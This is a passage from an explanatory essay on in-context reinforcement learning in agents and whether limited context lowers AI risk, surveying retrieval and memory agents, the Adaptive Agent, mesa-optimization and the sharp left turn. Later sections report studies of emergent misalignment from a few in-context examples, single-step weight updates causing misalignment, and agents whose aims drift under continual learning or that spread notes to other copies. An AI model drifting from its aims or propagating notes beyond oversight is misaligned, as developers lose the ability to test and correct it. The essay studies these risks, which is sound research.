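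More storage would probably not help here, since four tokens can easily hold a new pair of locations. The layout never changed within a training lifetime, so outer training did not push the agent to learn when to stop relying on its summary. The agent did much better when Wang and colleagues changed the maze in MazeRunner, and still reached 23.0 goals per 500 timesteps on the fourth map.

Recurrent Summary Memory was also slow to train. In Dark Key-to-Door, it took 4.4 to 5.2 million timesteps to reach 20 doors per lifetime, while every other agent that reached that level needed at most 3.6 million. Its memory use stays fixed during play, but each weight update replays entire lifetimes, so the memory needed for training grows with their length.

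### Looking up old episodes

Summarizing the history requires choosing what to keep before knowing what the agent will need. Retrieval postpones that choice by storing old experience unchanged and searching it later. *Retrieval-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent with a trained network that selects useful items from a dataset of past experience. Schmied and colleagues later applied retrieval to in-context learning with the Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer, which builds on a transformer that predicts actions given a target return.

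On a new task the agent starts with an empty store. After each episode, it cuts the episode into pieces of 50 timesteps and stores each piece with the 50 timesteps that followed, so that in a similar situation later it can see what happened last time. Each piece also gets a key, a list of numbers that describes it, so that the agent can compare the piece with its current situation.

To choose an action, the agent computes a key for its most recent timesteps and finds the 50 stored pieces with the most similar keys. It then ranks these by similarity plus the total reward of their episode, both scaled between 0 and 1. A piece with a similarity of 0.9 from a failed episode scores 0.9, while one with a similarity of 0.6 from the best episode so far scores 1.6. In most tasks the agent uses only the top piece, which it reads through extra attention layers.

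During outer training, the second part of the score instead depends on whether a piece comes from the same task. When Schmied and colleagues trained the network with random pieces from any task, the pieces were useless for predicting actions, so the network learned to ignore them and could not use its store later.

The keys come either from a transformer trained on similar tasks or from BERT, a language model trained only on text. The BERT version did about as well as the other, and did better in the largest version of Dark Key-to-Door. Its keys have 768 numbers, which comes to about 61 bytes per timestep. A full-history cache in the same transformer would take 16,384 bytes per token. The store still grows over the agent's lifetime, but slowly, and the amount the agent attends to stays the same.

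Schmied and colleagues tested the retrieval agent on 40 episodes in dark rooms of different sizes. In a room of 10 by 10 cells, it came close to the best possible score. In larger rooms it fell short but did better than Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which improved very little. In the largest room, those two agents had a context of two whole episodes, or 1,600 timesteps. The retrieval agent needed 300, including the piece it had retrieved, and trained almost seven times as fast. In unfamiliar mazes, it was the only agent that improved over 30 episodes. It reached an average reward of about 0.4 there, compared with 0.65 in the 100 mazes it had trained on.

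These are tasks where one good episode contains most of what the agent needs. Retrieval should work less well when the agent has to combine weak evidence from many episodes, for example to estimate how often an action succeeds, because the agent reads only one or a few pieces at a time. The ranking also favours episodes with high rewards, so the agent can miss a useful failure. Searching by similarity works poorly when a clue looks nothing like the situation where it matters. If a coloured light in the first episode shows which door to open in the tenth, a search for moments similar to standing at the doors is unlikely to find the light.

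Retrieval did not produce in-context learning on harder benchmarks. Schmied and colleagues tested it on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and DMControl, and on the Procgen video games. The retrieval agent had higher average scores on unseen tasks than the other methods. On Meta-World, for instance, it averaged 338, compared with 196 for the same kind of transformer without retrieval. But no method improved from one episode to the next on unseen tasks, so the higher scores are not evidence of learning by trial and error.

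Limited storage can't explain this, since the agent could search everything it had done. One possible cause is the small number of training tasks (45 for Meta-World, 11 for DMControl and 12 for Procgen). Schmied and colleagues also point to the training method. An agent that only learns to predict the next action in a recording doesn't learn which actions are good, so it may copy a bad example as readily as a good one. Even in the dark rooms, the agent sometimes walked back and forth between the same few cells until the episode ended. Schmied and colleagues suggest also training the agent to estimate how much reward each action will bring. They note that agents trained by reinforcement learning while interacting with their tasks, such as the Adaptive Agent and AMAGO, have adapted better.

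## How learning in context compares with the training that produced it

In many of these experiments, outer training limited agents more than storage did. This may matter for AI risk because developers choose the tasks and rewards for outer training and can test the finished agent before anyone uses it, while what the agent learns later, as it runs, is harder to foresee. If a limited history keeps that later learning small, the risk should be lower.

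### The argument from limited learning in context

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with fixed weights can learn about a task only from the history it stores.
2. That history is very short compared with the experience used in outer training.
3. If an agent has had far more experience in outer training than in context, most of its ability and aims come from outer training.
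4. Developers can inspect and shape the results of outer training before they deploy the agent.
5. Therefore, developers can inspect and shape most of what determines the agent's behaviour, and the agent is unlikely to gain large new abilities or new aims while it runs.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes a closely related comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly jump and the methods for keeping it safe stop working. People who expect it often point to human evolution, a slow outer process that produced brains, which learn much faster.

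Pope replies that the human leap happened because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost when each individual died. A brain that learns twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, human knowledge grows about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add to it. AI training has no comparable loss for developers to fix. To repeat the leap, they would have to build an inner learner, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope's argument depends on how resources are divided between the two levels of learning, and a short context window would strengthen it by limiting the inner level further.

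Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had considered a related question. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Developers spend far more computation on training many models than on running them, so training should do most of the work and leave behind a network of well-tuned habits. But they also explain why this may change when tasks are diverse. In their simplified model, the optimisation that goes into each task is

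(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose outer training applies P bits of optimisation in total across N tasks, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can apply x bits of optimisation to whatever task it faces uses f(x) of those P bits, and the rest go to tuning the network for individual tasks. Raising x by one bit gives each task one more bit of optimisation but removes about f′(x)/N bits of tuning from each. This is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N, so outer training gains more from producing a network that does its own optimisation when the tasks are more varied. Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computation at run time caps x. Limited memory could lower that cap.

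### Counting steps

The Adaptive Agent is an example of premise 2, that the history is comparatively short. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists 100 billion training steps for the main agent, while a lifetime of thirteen episodes has at most 3,900 timesteps, a ratio of about 26 million to one. Adding the 25 billion steps used to train the agent's teacher, a smaller network that it imitated at first, raises the ratio to 32 million to one. In game time, the agent had about 420 years of outer training and less than nine minutes to learn a new task.

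The paper's appendix indicates that a training step means one frame of experience. If it meant a weight update, the comparison would make no sense. For the smallest network, 92 billion steps at 1.14 billion operations per frame come to 1.05 × 10²⁰ operations, which matches the stated total of 1.0 × 10²⁰. (If the count includes frames the agent skips, the ratio falls to about 6.4 million to one.) Weight updates use stretches of 80 timesteps, so 100 billion steps allow at most 1.25 billion updates, and probably far fewer, because an update normally uses many stretches at once.

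The same comparison gives the opposite result for humans. In the roughly 6 million years since the human line split from that of chimpanzees, there have been about 300,000 generations of 20 years. By Pope's estimate, one person's brain makes 4,000 times that many updates before the age of 20. Evolution also never corrects a brain during its lifetime, whereas the Adaptive Agent's weights are updated on about 22 stretches of a training lifetime of 1,800 timesteps. The agent therefore differs in both respects from the arrangement that Pope says caused the human leap.

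The ratio varies enormously between agents, however:

| Agent | Timesteps of outer training | Longest lifetime in the test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Agent, main version | 100 billion | 3,900 | 26 million |
| Adaptive Agent, trained on up to 24 episodes | 50 billion | 14,400 | 3.5 million |
| ReLIC, searching houses | 1 billion | 32,000 | 31,000 |
| Recurrent Summary Memory, in a dark room | 8 million | 4,000 | 2,000 |

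All four agents' histories are much shorter than their outer training, as premise 2 requires. But the ratio in the first row is about 13,000 times the ratio in the last, and both of those agents learned well in context. The ratio seems to depend largely on how hard the family of tasks is to train on.

The total is also spread thinly across tasks. The main agent's curriculum drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks, an average of four training steps per task. The curriculum concentrated on a small part of the pool, but the pool did not include the test tasks. Outer training therefore gave the agent no experience of anything specific to a test task, such as its hidden rules, while the lifetime gave it up to 3,900 timesteps. Hubinger and colleagues divide by N for this reason. However, their model understates how much outer training helps here, because it assumes that tasks have nothing in common.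 The Adaptive Agent's tasks share a great deal, including how to move and how objects can combine.

### What a few thousand steps can do

On the harder test tasks, a few thousand timesteps took the Adaptive Agent from almost complete failure to a fairly good score. This counts against premise 3, that most ability comes from wherever most of the experience was, because the premise treats the number of steps as a measure of learning.

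A comparison with human players supports the same conclusion. The Adaptive Agents Team gave 100 players 23 practice tasks, then compared them with the agent on 30 new tasks designed by hand. The agent's median score rose with the number of episodes at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also compared each group with its own best performance. The agent still improved on a similar timescale to the players.

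The agent that Laskin and colleagues trained with Algorithm Distillation also needed fewer steps than its source algorithm, though it ended with a slightly lower score. It could learn quickly because it had already trained on thousands of the source algorithm's runs, much as people bring years of experience to a new game. A few steps in context can produce a large improvement, but part of that improvement may be due to earlier training.

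### What outer training supplies

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) examined what an agent that learns in context acquires from outer training. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior probability for each possible task, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and acts to maximize expected reward.

Suppose the task is to predict a coin whose bias is unknown. With a prior from the Beta family, the probability of heads after h heads and t tails is

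(h + α) / (h + t + α + β).

The numbers α and β describe the mix of coins in outer training, while h and t come from the context. After three heads in a row, an agent trained equally on coins of every bias (α = β = 1) should put the chance of another head at 80%. An agent trained on nearly fair coins (α = β = 50) should put it at 51%. Since both saw the same tosses, the difference comes from outer training.

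Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks of this kind and four two-armed bandits, all with lifetimes of 20 timesteps. They trained ten networks per task. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from Bayes-optimal behaviour.

They then compared the agents' internal computations. For each pair, they trained another network to translate one agent's internal state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state still produced the right output. The Bayes-optimal agent could closely reproduce what the trained network did. The reverse worked less well, probably because the trained networks kept unnecessary details. For example, the order of past tosses doesn't matter for predicting a coin, but a trained network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently.

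This is good evidence for premise 3, at least in small tasks. The prior and the rule for updating it come from outer training, and only the latest evidence comes from the history. Mikulik and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in complex tasks, where training may not converge or the network may not be able to represent the best policy. The Adaptive Agent had not converged after about five weeks of training, including the time spent training its teacher. It also seems to ignore how many episodes remain, although a Bayes-optimal agent might explore more when it has more time to benefit. The team says this could be the best policy for its tasks or a flaw in the training.

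The experiment gives less support to premise 4, that developers can inspect and shape what outer training produces. Mikulik and colleagues could recognise the computation inside their networks because they already had the exact solution to compare it with. Nobody has an exact solution for the Adaptive Agent's world or for a language model.

Shaping an agent's aims can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and would earn the same rewards either way. The developers would find out which it had learned only by testing it in a maze where the doors were another colour.

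### Outside the training distribution

Learning in context often weakens when a task is unlike those in outer training, which makes a leap to entirely new abilities less likely. In the coin example, the agent trained on nearly fair coins still puts the chance of heads at only 58% after a two-headed coin lands heads 20 times in a row, while the agent trained on all biases puts it at 95%. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be, and don't change their behaviour when they recognise that they lack knowledge.

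The Adaptive Agent failed Spacer Tool, a task that people could solve. The player must bring two objects together by pushing them with a third, because lifting or touching either one destroys it. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in the agent's world. This failure supports premise 3, since a lifetime of trial and error did not make up for what was missing from outer training.

Laskin and colleagues found that an agent's ability to learn in context, though it came from outer training, could extend beyond the tasks in that training. They used a ten-armed bandit in which the rewards favoured the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. RL², which trained directly on reward, did not learn the reversed version. The Algorithm Distillation agent did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned to imitate, possibly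 because UCB starts with no preference between odd and even arms.

Poor performance on unfamiliar tasks is also more reassuring about an agent's abilities than about its aims, because an agent can remain competent in a new setting while pursuing the wrong goal. The agent in the red-door example might find its way through an unfamiliar maze and go straight to a red object that isn't a door.

### How little context can change an agent's aims

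The Adaptive Agent receives its goal as six numbers, one of which encodes whether the goal is negated. Changing that number turns "hold the black cube" into "do not hold the black cube" without changing the weights. This is a simple case where a tiny part of the context determines what the agent pursues. It is no cause for alarm, because the developers designed this input and trained the agent on a wide range of goals.

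In language models, context can have effects that developers did not intend. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* reports a test of models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen). The researchers put a few examples from a narrow domain into the context, then asked harmless questions on other topics. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain. The effect appeared with as few as two examples, and larger models were typically more susceptible. A short context window would not prevent the effect, since two examples fit in almost any window.

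The researchers supplied these examples, so the models did not arrive at the behaviour through trial, error and reward. The experiment therefore shows that context can broadly change a model's behaviour, but not that in-context reinforcement learning would do so by itself. The models may also have picked up both good and bad behaviour in outer training, and the examples may only have selected between them. Premise 3 would then still hold, but the conclusion would be doubtful, because developers can't rely on having shaped a model's behaviour if a context they never tested brings out something different.

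### Learning that outlasts the window

Under Premise 1, an agent with fixed weights depends on its stored history, and the step ratio is based on the assumption that this history lasts for one lifetime. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche compares current AI systems to people who can't form new memories, because the systems lose everything they learn in context when the conversation ends. Knoche suggests that this could soon change.

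*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the introduction to a 2026 series of posts, lists five places where an agent can keep what it learns: its weights, its context window, a separate memory bank, its tools, and the software that runs it. Coding agents already keep files of notes for later use. Like the summary memories of smaller agents, these notes remain available beyond the context window, and agents can also use them in other tasks.

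According to Pope, human progress accelerated when what people learned began to outlast them. The Adaptive Agent's outer training contains as much experience as 26 million of its lifetimes, but a million copies running at once would collect that much in under four hours. If the copies pooled this experience, they might not learn much from it, but the ratio of a single lifetime to outer training would no longer be a useful limit.

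Pope thinks AI systems that keep refining their own training data are riskier than AI doing ordinary research on AI. Feedback loops could move such systems away from human values. Pope still thinks the risk is manageable and expects nothing as abrupt as the human leap, because developers have no billionfold reserve of unused learning to draw on.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope's explanation of one leap does not make evolution worthless as evidence, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A comment under Pope's post adds that humans made a second leap with farming, long after they developed culture. This suggests that bringing many capable learners together can matter in its own right.

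Changing the weights after deployment would challenge premise 4 more directly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the same 2026 series, argues that safety work would lose its "last-mover advantage". At present, developers can make the last changes to a model, test it, and leave it fixed. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* likewise points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model's safety training is in the same weights as its other abilities, so later learning could overwrite it.

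Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that a single gradient step can make a language model misaligned, so testing its answers beforehand is not enough to certify its alignment. Certifying it would require examining the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after the update. If they are right, we can infer little from billions of earlier training steps about how much the next one can change the model.

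*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's aims might shift as it keeps learning. Its work might reward behaviour that the developers would never have chosen to train, much as people paid by the hour can become less honest about their time. The agent might think about conflicts between its goals and settle them unexpectedly. Or copies that share a memory might pass new aims to one another.

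All three are easier to deal with if the agent stores what it learns as text, because developers can read, filter and delete the notes. But text is also easy to copy, so an agent could spread its notes to other agents without access to its own weights. Testing also becomes harder, because an agent with months of memories may behave differently from the fresh copy that passed the original tests, and developers would struggle to build up equally realistic memories before release.
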